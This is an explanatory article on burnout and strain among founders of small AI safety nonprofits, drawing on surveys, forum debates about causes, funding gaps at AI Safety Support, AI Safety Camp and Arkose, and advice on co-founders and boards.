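# Burnout and mental strain among founders of small AI safety organizations

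## Who the founders are and how common strain is

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits. A small nonprofit might do research, train newcomers, run a campaign or maintain a directory of courses and jobs. It can consist of one or two salaried people and some volunteers, on a budget of around $100,000 a year. One of those people is usually the founder, who started the organization and carries final responsibility for its money, staff and direction. A solo founder does so alone. Many founders believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

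Founders have written a fair amount about the strain of this work, mostly on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion board of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong belongs to a neighbouring community with a long-standing interest in reasoning and AI. Ambitious Impact (AIM), which came out of EA, runs the Charity Entrepreneurship incubator programme, which trains would-be founders, pairs them up and helps them start charities. Most of those charities work on global health or animal welfare, but several newer incubators, such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, focus on AI safety.

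### What the job consists of

Founders do their organization's core work, such as running experiments or teaching a course, along with everything that nobody else is there to do. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, by a specialist who spent 12 years building early-stage nonprofits in other sectors, describes how the first year tends to go. The organization has no board and no rule about who decides what, until a funder, a new hire or a quarrel forces the founder to address them. The founder puts off data-protection policies and financial compliance, although without them the organization may be unable to take money or employ anyone legally. Once more than two people are involved, all coordination runs through the founder. Founders also tend to hire for the most visible gap, when a researcher who has founded an organization often most needs someone to take over operations.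 The specialist is new to AI safety and invites correction, so the account draws on experience from other sectors. But it fits what AI safety organizations pay to hand off. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, houses AI safety projects inside its own registered charity and takes over their accounting, human resources, and grant and expense management.

No founder starts with all the skills the job needs. A charity co-founder reports in *Writing about my job* that the two people running the project were good at networking, which it needed, but were still learning to raise funds. Some founders start straight out of college, so for many of them the first serious management job is also the first with final responsibility for other people's salaries. If one grant ends before the next arrives, the founder has to decide what to stop.

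The job may also bring less recognition than research does. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the researcher training programme MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that status, pay and access to good offices and advisers go disproportionately to researchers, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organizations. Kidd is a founder himself, declares the conflict of interest and calls the post "a lot of hot takes". One commenter thought the arguments were weak but agreed that more people should start organizations. If Kidd is even partly right, researchers who found nonprofits give up some of their research for work that earns less recognition.

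### Burnout, chronic strain and illness

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, loss of motivation and reduced ability to work after prolonged strain, and a long weekend doesn't fix it. Chronic strain is milder, continuing stress that impairs rest, motivation or boundaries but leaves a person able to function and isn't a clinical disorder. A founder who answers email at midnight, sleeps badly and still delivers the grant report on time may be under chronic strain but not close to burnout.

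Clinical illnesses such as major depressive disorder and generalised anxiety disorder have diagnostic criteria that a clinician has to apply. A questionnaire can flag people who probably meet the criteria, but it also flags some who don't. People on forums and in surveys often say "burnout" for any of these conditions and for plain tiredness, which makes the available numbers harder to interpret than they seem.

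### The Clearer Thinking survey

The most relevant numbers come from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organization that makes psychological self-improvement tools. It posted an open, anonymous link on the EA Forum and invited anyone who worked or had worked on "high-impact problems". Its examples were existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety. Clearer Thinking asked respondents whether they found the work psychologically hard, how hard and in what ways, and what had helped.

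Spencer Greenberg, who founded Clearer Thinking, presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers. He said that between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez (2026), puts the number at about 80 in her written summary of the episode. Respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45, and most had been in their field for less than ten years. They picked their difficulties from a list.

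| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties, 52% said that these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg said that very few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Rodriguez found that combination odd and asked whether the questionnaires were missing something. Greenberg answered that major depression and generalised anxiety are particular patterns, and that a person can struggle a good deal without fitting either. Most of what he described is chronic strain.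 The 59% figure for burnout is also imprecise, since he allowed that respondents might mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function.

Even a random sample of this size would leave each percentage uncertain by roughly 9 to 12 points in either direction, and this sample was not random. People chose to click on a link to a survey about psychological challenges, which probably attracted those who had some. But founders in serious trouble may have stopped reading the forum months earlier and so missed the survey. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

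The bigger problem is that the survey's published results don't separate founders from employees, or AI safety from animal welfare or global health. Clearer Thinking promised to share what it learned with the community, but it doesn't seem to have published a fuller write-up with those breakdowns since the podcast. So we can't get a burnout rate for AI safety workers from this survey, let alone for the founders among them.

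A smaller survey, *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk*, was limited to AI safety. It covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom only 17 held an AI safety role at the time; the other 20 hoped to get one. About two thirds felt lonely or disconnected often or sometimes. That is double the Clearer Thinking figure for loneliness, but respondents answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", and "sometimes" is a much lower bar than picking loneliness from a list of one's problems. Many of them also lived far from the field's main hubs.

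The Clearer Thinking survey also had no comparison group, so its 59% figure is hard to interpret without data on other workers. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) surveyed people in the technology industry, about 6,000 of them according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), and 54.7% reported at least moderate burnout, up from 44.7% a year earlier. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 59% doesn't look like evidence that something unusual is happening to people who work on catastrophic risk. In the technology survey, founders and employees of small companies were doing best, and burnout rose with company size. That counts against the simple idea that starting an organization wears people out. The finding applies only partly to nonprofit founders, who can seek larger grants if they succeed but don't have a startup founder's chance of getting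 rich. Founders who burned out and quit would also no longer appear in the survey as founders.

### The dispute over causes

In August 2026 Julian Hazell used the Clearer Thinking figures in an EA Forum post arguing that anxiety and stress are a serious problem in AI safety. He assumed that AI safety workers were similar to the rest of the sample or somewhat worse off, and said he hadn't checked. He also had the AI model Claude Fable 5 estimate how much of its output the field loses to these problems. The estimate was 6 to 7%, with a plausible range of about 3 to 13%. Hazell had only skimmed the working and guessed that the true loss was larger. I wouldn't rely on the estimate, since it can hardly be more reliable than the survey data available to the model. The argument in the comments about why people in the field feel this way was more useful.

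One side attributes the strain to the subject itself. A commenter who favoured dedicated support wrote of compassion fatigue and something close to vicarious trauma in people who think about catastrophe all day. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist with clients in the field describes patterns that seem peculiar to it, and therapists told Rodriguez about a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which people compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down. The therapists' observations come from people who sought therapy, so they show that such patterns exist but not how common they are. *Knowing too much alone* draws a parallel with climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated, but its author acknowledges that this is an analogy and knows of no study of AI safety workers. The Korean reporter 이원지 (2026), relaying a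 Financial Times article, wrote that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken leave because of psychological difficulties. A steady salary evidently doesn't protect everyone, but a handful of cases can't establish how common the problem is.

Zsolt Kelly-Bene disagreed. He granted that the burden of existential risk is partly responsible, but called that explanation flattering because it lets people attribute their distress to the importance of their work. His more mundane explanation was long hours, poor boundaries, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers. Early-career academics face all of these without the burden of existential risk, so he compared the survey results with figures for PhD students and postdocs, which he had used GPT to find. The two groups look similar at first glance, but the original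 studies make the similarity less certain.

Kelly-Bene compared the 45% of respondents to the Clearer Thinking survey who had considered leaving or cutting back with the 51% of postdocs in a 2020 Nature poll who had considered leaving active research specifically because of work-related mental-health concerns. The postdoc figure was higher even though the question was stricter. However, the more than 7,600 people in 93 countries who answered the poll chose to do so, and Nature ran it in June and July of an exceptionally bad year, while universities were freezing recruitment because of the pandemic.

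The depression figures are even less comparable. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, pooled 16 studies of 23,469 PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Nine studies of 15,626 students gave an estimate of 17% for anxiety. The 24% is not directly comparable with the 29% who reported hopelessness or depression to Clearer Thinking, because those respondents picked an item from a list, while the students scored above a threshold on a screening questionnaire. Greenberg's remark that very few of his respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder is a closer match. The PhD students look worse off by that measure, but the comparison is rough because he gave no percentage. Satinsky and colleagues also caution that screening questionnaires identify about twice as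 many cases of depression as structured clinical interviews do.

There is also no single academic rate to compare with. The studies that Satinsky and colleagues pooled reported depression rates from 10% to 47%, and *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* found that 57% of participants scored above the cutoff for moderate-to-severe depression. Kelly-Bene's 24% figure for loneliness traces back to *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 222 doctoral researchers during a German lockdown. These rates vary so much that someone could make AI safety look healthier or less healthy than academia by choosing which study to cite.

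The commenter who had stressed the burden of the work replied that academia was a poor comparison because it combines bad pay with too many PhDs and too few secure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The commenter argued that if AI safety workers report similar distress without those pressures, something else must be causing it, and catastrophic risk is the obvious candidate.

Kelly-Bene disputed the premise that plenty of money in a field means stable jobs for the people in it. He cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time positions at self-described AI safety organizations in 2025, which is probably a few thousand too low, and a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places for 2026. The first number counts jobs at one moment and the second counts places over a year, so they can't be used as a ratio, but they suggest that temporary work is a large part of the field.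 Many fellowships last from nine weeks to five months, after which the fellow applies for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Among 647 alumni of nine programmes, 21.5% had done a further fellowship. Postdocs, by comparison, tend to get funding by the year. He conceded that some fellowships pay well, and that nobody has published a proper census of how many people in AI safety hold stable jobs.

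This answer seems to me the stronger one on the facts about employment, but it doesn't establish what causes the distress.

If insecure contracts account for most of the distress among postdocs, a similar rate in AI safety could come from similar insecurity, or just as well from somewhat better security combined with dread about the risk. Separating the two would take comparisons inside AI safety. One comparison would be between people with permanent salaries and people on six-month grants who hold the same views about the risk. Another would be between people in the same kind of job who disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

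Even that might not fully separate the causes, because they reinforce each other. Another commenter pointed out that the belief in enormous stakes causes the stress and also leads people to change careers and work so hard. A founder who thinks there are only a few years left may accept a short grant and a seven-day week that they would refuse in any other job. Acting on the belief can also help. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began concrete work.

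The disagreement affects where money should go. If short contracts cause much of the damage, funders could help many people at once by changing how they pay for work, whereas therapy and coaching have to reach people one at a time. Kelly-Bene therefore wants surveys that follow how people move through grants, fellowships and jobs. For founders, such a survey would also need to record whether anyone shares the final responsibility and how much runway the organization has, meaning the number of months it can pay its costs from the money it already has.

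## Funding gaps at AI Safety Support, AI Safety Camp and Arkose

### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support was a small charity for people who wanted to work on AI safety but had no contacts in the field. Linda Linsefors announced it in November 2020, and JJ Hepburn was running it when it closed. It published a newsletter and a long page of links, moderated a Slack workspace for alignment researchers, acted as a fiscal sponsor, and offered free health coaching and conversations with newcomers. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* page lists $425,000 in grants up to July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Future Fund gave $200,000 each, and EA Funds gave the rest. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

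On 30 July 2023 Hepburn posted *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, a short notice of an indefinite pause that had in practice begun earlier. Hepburn wrote that lack of money was one factor among others, and wasn't looking for offers of funding. One commenter believed money was the whole explanation. Another asked whether the cause was burnout or a lack of funds, and Hepburn answered, "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds."

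The charity ran out of money while waiting for a decision on its application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a part of EA Funds that made small grants for early-stage work. Hepburn didn't say when the money ran out or how long the charity had been waiting. By July even full funding would not have helped, because Hepburn no longer wanted to be in charge the next time the charity needed money. The prospect of more fundraising was therefore part of the reason for stopping. But Hepburn didn't say when the burnout began or what caused it, so it isn't clear whether the funding gap was the cause.

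A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF hadn't decided because it was short of money. If the application had been below the fund's usual bar, the LTFF would already have rejected it. A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had been talking to a donor who could have paid for a whole year. The donor held back mainly because the LTFF was still undecided, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and so must have concerns. If Hepburn had known about the shortage, a single conversation might have kept the charity going, at least financially.

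### Arkose and AI Safety Camp

Arkose approached experienced machine learning professionals, often people who had published at the main conferences, and talked to them one-to-one about moving into safety research. It held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the first call had sped up their involvement. Only 52% gave feedback, so this amounts to about 126 of the 311 people.

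Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. Its closing statement says that over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones, and received little feedback, often none. With a short runway, the team chose to close rather than redesign the programme around guesses about what funders wanted. When a reader asked why the funders had declined, the only reason the team could suggest was that clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off the subject. The statement doesn't mention burnout, so whether the staff were exhausted is unknown, and Arkose can be counted only as a funding failure.

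AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which newcomers work in small teams on research or advocacy projects. It has run since 2018 and has nearly closed more than once. In June 2023, a month before Hepburn's announcement, it froze a year's salary for three staff. It had also set aside $255,000 of FTX money in case the bankrupt company's estate demanded it back. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen ran the ninth camp as volunteers. They couldn't pay themselves from the remaining $99,000 from SFF, which was for participants' stipends. In the camp's December 2023 *Funding Case*, they described themselves as "a little worn out from running operations".

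A month later, in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) warned that they had no savings left to live on while they worked unpaid. One donor had given €5,000. Five others had pledged $7,000, which they would get back unless the total reached $28,000.

AI Safety Camp survived and ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025. Donors gave $73,000 towards it, and early grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $30,000. The camp's announcement for the 11th edition set the same months in 2026. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $200,000 for the camp, payable through Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that Hepburn had moved on to, but $110,000 of that was a matching pledge, which SFF pays only as other people donate. In early 2026 the camp was raising money for a 12th edition with $90,000 of the match still unclaimed, and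 the remainder was $50,000 in a later version of the appeal. The first $126,000 would cover salaries and project costs, and an optional second tier would provide runway for longer-term planning.

The clearest report of burnout at the camp concerns an edition held years before the 2024 warning. In comments on the 11th camp's fundraiser, AI Safety Camp organizer Ellen said he had been burned out during the third edition, which the team ran in a Spanish hotel on a very small budget. He considered it one of the two worst editions. The camp continued afterward, and he didn't say that the budget had caused his burnout.

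### What a four-month wait does

Suppose an organization spends $12,000 a month and has $72,000 in the bank, which gives it six months of runway. If the founder applies for a grant after one month and the funder takes four months to decide, the organization will have $12,000 left when the founder hears back, enough for one more month.

If the answer is yes and the money arrives within that month, everyone gets paid. If the transfer takes two months, the organization misses a month of salaries despite winning the grant. If the answer is no, the founder has a month to tell the staff, end contracts and close the accounts. A new application with the same wait would get an answer at the end of month nine, three months after the last payday. If the first funder takes six months instead of four, the money runs out a month before the decision, which is the position Hepburn was in.

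Staff contracts make this worse. If an employee is entitled to two months' notice, the organization must give it by the end of month four to be able to pay them through the notice period. The application is still pending then, so a careful founder may have to give someone notice a month before learning that the grant was approved.

Founders can stretch the money by not paying themselves. If $7,000 of the monthly $12,000 is the founder's salary, the rate AI Safety Camp used in its budgets, giving it up in month five makes the remaining $12,000 last almost two and a half months instead of one. Ellen and Linsefors went without pay for a whole edition of the camp. This keeps the organization running, but the founder's household bears the shortfall, which doesn't appear in the organization's accounts.

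Arkose took the obvious precaution of applying to several funders at once, but funders' decisions aren't independent. Hepburn's donor was waiting for the LTFF. The same person had evaluated AI Safety Camp for both SFF and the LTFF. The organizers wrote that he was too busy, and guessed that most of the projects hadn't interested him much. Austin Chen made a small donation to the 11th camp and hesitated to give more, partly because he couldn't see why other donors weren't excited. The person who had given the €5,000 drew the opposite conclusion because they were unimpressed by the competence of the field's funders. But if most donors reason as Chen did, an organization can lose several grants because of one funder's unexplained silence.

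### Rethink Priorities' attempt to start new projects

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, met some of the same obstacles in 2023 when it tried to incubate projects to reduce existential risk from AI, so bad luck or unconvincing work may not fully explain the three organizations' troubles. Ben Snodin, who led the team, reported that it spent about two and a half person-years on this between April and December. The team listed around 300 ideas, looked seriously at 19 and searched for founders for four. One founding team was due to start in January 2024 with about $65,000 in initial funding.

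The team then moved away from incubation. Funders set a higher bar than Snodin had expected, the major ones took longer to answer, and they were sceptical of incubation itself. Funding that would give founders financial stability was also very hard to find, and he thought this might have deterred some of the most experienced candidates. He also found fewer strong founders than he had hoped, and AI projects needed specialist knowledge that his team of generalists lacked. He held most of these views with low confidence, having run only one full founder search.

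Snodin expected funding to improve significantly within one to two years, and in total it has. SFF's 2025 round recommended $34.3 million, compared with its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026, and its *Closing the LTFF* describes one alternative for applicants, Lightcone Commons. This joint funding platform, started by the LTFF fund manager Oliver Habryka, expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. There is also more practical help, including a public list of fiscal sponsors, incubators and investors announced in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*.

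The founder's position has changed less. EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with a Transformative AI Fund, whose full-time head is meant to answer applicants quickly and reliably. EA Funds hasn't promised replies within a set number of weeks, and it warned that they would be slower in the first months. The new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, which would keep the example organization going for a year at most. EA Funds says a $25,000 grant often decides whether a pilot happens, but a first grant of that size would last the organization two months. EA Funds also writes that for most people, starting something means weighing months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, which is close to what Snodin found in 2023.

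### Why funders say no, and say it slowly

A grantmaker named James, whose examples come mostly from animal advocacy, gives the funder's side in *What I didn't expect about being a funder*. He thinks 5 to 10% of the money for a cause might reasonably go to speculative projects, but he sees far more of them than that would pay for, and each failure uses up money that a proven programme could have spent. He also argues that somebody has to refuse ineffective charities because, unlike a company that nobody needs, they can survive as long as they tell donors a good story. He has heard of open rounds that reject 90 to 95% of applicants, and he rarely has time to explain each refusal in a call.

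He also distrusts warnings that staff will lose their jobs without his grant, because he has seen nothing happen after he declined. This is awkward for founders whose warnings are sincere. The AI Safety Camp organizers meant theirs, but it didn't come true because enough small donors responded. A funder who saw only the headline and the tenth camp a year later could reasonably discount the next warning.

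The LTFF had reasons for turning the camp down. Habryka, who evaluated it, said in a comment reposted under the warning that he was unexcited about almost all the research directions and thought the project leaders were much weaker than in earlier years. He considered funding only the few teams he liked. Linsefors defended the low bar as deliberate, because the camp is partly for people whom more selective programmes miss. This was an ordinary disagreement about quality, which a faster decision would not have settled.

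The LTFF was slow because it relied on people who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research. It valued their judgement, but they had little time to assess the many small applications. Grants to individuals or for work close to politics also took a disproportionate amount of legal effort. Large funders work at a scale where assessing small grants or replying within weeks is rarely practical, according to EA Funds. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest grantmaker, wrote that it preferred to hand its small-grant programmes to other bodies when it could.

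The argument for short grants is that a funder loses less on failed projects by committing six months at a time. EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional big success making up for the rest. A funder with fifty grants can withstand forty failures, but founders can't spread their risk this way because they have one organization and usually one income.

### The remedies

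Better communication is the easiest remedy, and Hepburn thought it would help applicants a lot however long decisions took. A fund could tell applicants that it is short of money, that they are above its usual bar, or that they shouldn't expect news before a certain date. Hepburn could have shown such a message to the donor who was hesitating. James's objection about time mostly doesn't apply, because the fund can send most of this information to everyone at once. Individual feedback on rejections takes much longer, though Arkose's experience suggests that even two sentences would have helped the team decide whether to redesign the programme.

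SFF partly addresses slow decisions through "speculation grants", which pay some applicants before a round finishes. It had already paid out $6.15 million of its 2025 recommendations this way when it announced them. AI Safety Camp's speculation grant was $20,000, which in the example would extend the remaining runway from one month to more than two and a half.

Longer grants reduce how often the problem comes up. If a funder takes four months to decide, a founder on six-month grants has to reapply within two months of being paid, while one on twelve-month grants has eight months. Snodin suggested a founder-in-residence programme with a 12-month contract, and Ellen argued that organizers could plan properly and commit fully if they knew the next edition's funding was secure. But longer grants also tie up funders' money in projects that may be failing. Funders could get part of the benefit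 without a longer commitment by deciding on renewals well before a grant ends. SFF's matching pledges, by contrast, require founders to raise more money elsewhere. SFF wants recipients to depend less on a single source, and it gave applicants who accepted a match a boost in its evaluation.

Closure money would pay for notice periods and for handing over any work worth keeping, perhaps $24,000 to $36,000 for the example organization. The closest example in these cases is the camp organizers' request for back pay. Funders may reasonably object to spending on an organization they have just declined to support. But James wants more charities to close when their work isn't effective, and he quotes the founders of the Maternal Health Initiative, which did close, on how the hardship closing causes people becomes a barrier for larger organizations. Two months' guaranteed pay for the staff would lower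 that barrier and let an exhausted founder stop before the organization runs out of money.

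## Co-founders and boards

An exhausted founder can take a month off only if somebody else, most obviously a co-founder, can run the organization. Charity Entrepreneurship has published detailed advice on finding a co-founder and staying on good terms with them. It is drawn mostly from global health and animal charities, and people starting AI safety organizations get much the same advice.

### The case for two founders

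Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to Successfully Pick a Co-Founder* recommends founding in pairs. Two people can support each other when things go badly, which makes them more likely to keep going, and each brings skills that the other lacks. With a third founder, there are more opinions to reconcile, two founders can get into the habit of outvoting the third, and the extra salary uses money that an untested charity needs to try out its programme.

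The salary argument applies to the second founder too. Two founders may raise money faster than one, but the second salary leaves them less time to do it. In the earlier example of an organization with six months of runway, a co-founder on the same $7,000 a month raises monthly spending from $12,000 to $19,000 and cuts the runway to less than four months. If a funder takes four months to decide, the pair will run out of money before they hear back, even if they apply on the first day.

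Charity Entrepreneurship makes the case for co-founders but calls the research mixed, citing a New York University study in which solo founders did better than others in business. It also advises people who can't find a good match to start alone and bring someone in later rather than settle for a poor one. Both caveats are about whether the organization succeeds, and a solo founder could outperform a pair and still be more worn out.

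Persistence isn't always good for founders. A co-founder who helps someone through a bad month can also keep them in a project they should have left. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to Strengthen Your Co-Founder Relationship* treats a few months without salary as manageable if the team stays committed. Linsefors and Ellen kept AI Safety Camp going this way and suffered somewhat for it.

### Trial tasks, check-ins and the founders' agreement

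Before committing, potential co-founders compare how many years they want to give the project, how much they want to work and how freely they like to spend money. Then they do a small piece of real work together, such as a research summary or a fundraising plan. In the AIM programme, participants try such tasks with several partners over two months. Enjoying the work and producing something better than either would have alone is a good sign. Charity Entrepreneurship wants friends to do this too, since they may only have spent free time together, and to accept that the charity will probably come before the friendship in a conflict.

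Once they have paired up, the founders spend some evenings together, over dinner or a film, without talking about running the charity. They schedule these evenings because urgent work would otherwise take their place.

Co-founders also hold a separate check-in, for example two hours once a month, on how happy they are and how well they work together. Charity Entrepreneurship suggests seven questions about what each founder is grateful for, how satisfied each is outside work and at work, what they have recently achieved together, what they could improve quickly, what will take longer to improve, and what their vision is. It also suggests taking few or no notes so that people speak more openly.

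The most formal tool is a written founders' agreement, which co-founders revise every 3, 6 or 12 months. It sets out who is responsible for what, which decisions they make together, and how they break a deadlock, perhaps by asking an outsider or running an experiment. It also covers working hours, weekends, holidays, which messages count as urgent, and how each founder will look after their own health and development.

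The agreement helps most if it is specific, because a statement like "We value balance" won't settle an argument about a Sunday deadline. The founders might agree that neither works more than 50 hours in an ordinary week, that each takes five weeks off a year while the other covers, and that a named adviser decides if they still disagree after two weeks. A founder who later finds the limit unrealistic can then propose changing it, which is easier than accusing the other of not doing their share.

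### Catalyze Impact and co-founder matching

In its first announcement, Catalyze Impact proposed a programme like Charity Entrepreneurship's for AI safety research organizations, with one month online and two in London. The pilot, in the winter of 2024/25, had a longer online phase. According to Catalyze's *AI safety incubation program applications open*, participants first tested possible partnerships through joint projects in November and December. Each pair then decided whether to commit, and Catalyze judged whether they were ready to continue. Those who continued spent January working together in London, with access to mentors, possible funders and a stipend on request.

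AIM usually gives founders a charity idea that its researchers have vetted. Catalyze asked participants to bring their own research plan or be willing to join someone else's. Catalyze's approach probably makes matching harder, because a person who has spent a year on an agenda wants a partner for that agenda.

Catalyze Impact built its programme around finding co-founders. By its own count, it drew more than 200 applicants and incubated 11 organizations. Participants reported that the programme had made their organization possible or sped it up by 11 months on average. But seven of the 11 organizations in its published cohort list had a single founder. That isn't necessarily a failure, since some were recruiting and some may have sensibly turned down a poor match.

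AIM had a similar experience with for-profit companies. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) reports that 38 founders launched 24 startups. Unless some of them started more than one, at least ten of the startups had only one founder from the programme. Baas and T.K. think that incubators devoted to a single area, such as healthcare in India, would make it easier to match co-founders. AI safety is already a single area, but it evidently contains enough separate research agendas to keep potential co-founders from pairing up.

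Founders can also look for co-founders through less formal routes, such as matching events. AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting organizations in the field, held one in San Francisco that grouped its 50 attendees by the problem they were working on. Founders who meet a candidate this way still need to do a trial task together.

### Coordinal's two splits

Coordinal Research tried to automate AI safety research. A researcher would type a request, such as repeating a published experiment with one change, and Coordinal's software would write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of its steps. Coordinal formed through a merger of Vectis AI and Lyra Research, the project Ronak Mehta had taken through Catalyze. Mehta had first planned a nonprofit but set up a for-profit Delaware corporation in 2025, partly out of frustration with how slowly nonprofit funders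 answered. An investor put in $125,000 for a right to future shares.

Mehta had already worked with one possible co-founder from the Catalyze programme, and they parted in January 2025. Mehta then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, who had been in the same cohort with a similar project. Each owned half the company, with Thibodeau as chief executive and Mehta in charge of technology. By August they were building separate prototypes, and in October they split. Mehta started again with a new co-founder in November, and that partnership ended in late January 2026.

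In a postmortem later that year, Mehta concluded that both splits were right and should have come sooner, or that going solo from the start might have been better. Mehta also argued that the standard advice to have a co-founder is partly a hedge for funders, because a funder who backs two founders still has one if the other leaves. But most startups fail, so founders can spend much of their time on partnerships that won't work out.

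This partly matches the view of Charity Entrepreneurship, which also thinks having no co-founder is better than having the wrong one. The January 2025 split even looks like matching done properly, because the two parted before they had a company to divide. The later splits were harder. Winding down a company with two equal owners took time and care, and the next split meant negotiating over intellectual property and fair pay.

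Charity Entrepreneurship's suggested topics for a founders' agreement don't include what happens when someone leaves. Coordinal's experience is a good reason to add it. While they are still on good terms, founders can settle who keeps the code, what happens to the shares and how much notice pay a departing founder gets.

The suggestion of going solo is harder to accept. By mid-February 2026, a few weeks after the last split, Mehta was burned out. Mehta was building an organization, raising money, doing research engineering and running cloud infrastructure, unpaid and often alone. The postmortem describes this as unsustainable and records little appetite for continuing alone. Starting solo would have avoided two separations, but Mehta would have had this workload from the beginning. Working solo might have gone better with a year's funding and a hired engineer.

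Mehta chose not to explain why the partnerships failed and showed the text to both former co-founders before publishing it. This was considerate, but without the reasons, readers can't tell whether monthly check-ins would have helped.

### When to split up

Habiba Banu and Roxanne Heston started Spiro, a tuberculosis charity, through AIM in November 2023, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Spiro* page. Banu wrote in a 2026 update on the EA Forum that Heston had left after a three-month handover, making Banu the sole chief executive. A reader who runs an incubation programme asked what could have prevented Heston from leaving so soon.

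Banu questioned whether it is always ideal for two founders to stay long term. Some AIM charities had done very well with one founder from the start. In a number of others, one founder left at around two years, which seemed the right decision because by then the charity could support a single leader with a senior team. As Banu understood it, AIM had slightly changed its message to new founders to allow for this. The change looks modest, since Charity Entrepreneurship still promises participants a carefully matched co-founder in 2026, and Ambitious Impact says it is open to a specialist founding alone but expects to pair that person with a generalist.

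A good handover still leaves one person with final responsibility. Banu wrote that everything at Spiro still went through the chief executive and listed this dependence among the risks of expanding from 7 districts to 30.

John Salter, founder of the mental health charity Overcome, also replied to the incubator. Overcome has coached 40 or 50 charity founders, and he wrote that almost all those who had broken up with a co-founder thought afterwards that it had happened too slowly. He added that nearly all the breakups that seemed preventable in hindsight involved feelings that people had kept to themselves until they became resentful, and that the risk was greater among more agreeable founders. He urged incubators to pair founders very carefully and then make it easy for them to part quickly and on good terms.

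Salter hears things that founders don't publish, since criticising a former partner is bad for one's career. But his sample consists of founders who took up coaching, and it leans towards AIM, since more than half of AIM's charities have had a founder in the programme, as he wrote in *John Salter's Quick takes*. Hindsight is also a problem, both for his evidence and for Mehta's conclusion, because the last few months of a partnership look wasted once it has ended. Co-founders who went through a bad period and recovered don't wish they had split during it, and nobody has counted them.

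Salter's experience doesn't show that a founder in a difficult partnership should leave. His point about resentment is more useful, because it suggests that some pairs needed to talk earlier rather than split up earlier. Charity Entrepreneurship's monthly check-in gives them a chance to talk, but two agreeable people could answer all seven questions politely without raising their concerns. A blunter question would help, such as whether each would still choose the other today. The founders could also use the first three-month revision of their agreement to decide whether to continue, so that neither has to start an argument to raise the subject.

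### Working alone at Formation Research

Alfie Lamerton founded Formation Research to study how AI could make extreme concentrations of power permanent. Under the plan in *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, a Manifund funding appeal, he would run it alone for the first grant year and hire a researcher in the second half only if he raised the full amount. He has since been recruiting a founding team to study secret loyalties, in which AI systems covertly serve a particular person or group.

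Lamerton worked remotely for part of this time and found himself more isolated from the AI safety community. He read posts and talked to Adam Jones, who had helped him start the organization, but their conversations were occasional and planned. He thinks he made much less progress than he did at LISA, a shared AI safety office in London, where he was constantly explaining his project to people and noticing what didn't make sense. He describes a loss of feedback but doesn't report burnout or distress. A solo founder working from home can spend weeks on a mistake that a colleague would have spotted quickly.

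He also got help with work that a co-founder might otherwise have done. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and Impact Ops, which handles administration for nonprofits, helped with contracts, grants and legal structure, so these took only about 5% of his working time.

Constellation's residency in Berkeley puts three to six founding teams in the same building for six months. Teams meet regularly with a staff partner and have a review around month four. This should help with isolation, but members of other teams can't approve the payroll or take over a grant report when a founder is ill.

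### What a board can do

A charity's board is the group of people who are legally responsible for it and can replace its chief executive. Its members are called trustees in Britain and usually directors in the United States. New organizations often put off forming a board because it feels premature, according to the operations specialist's account of the first year.

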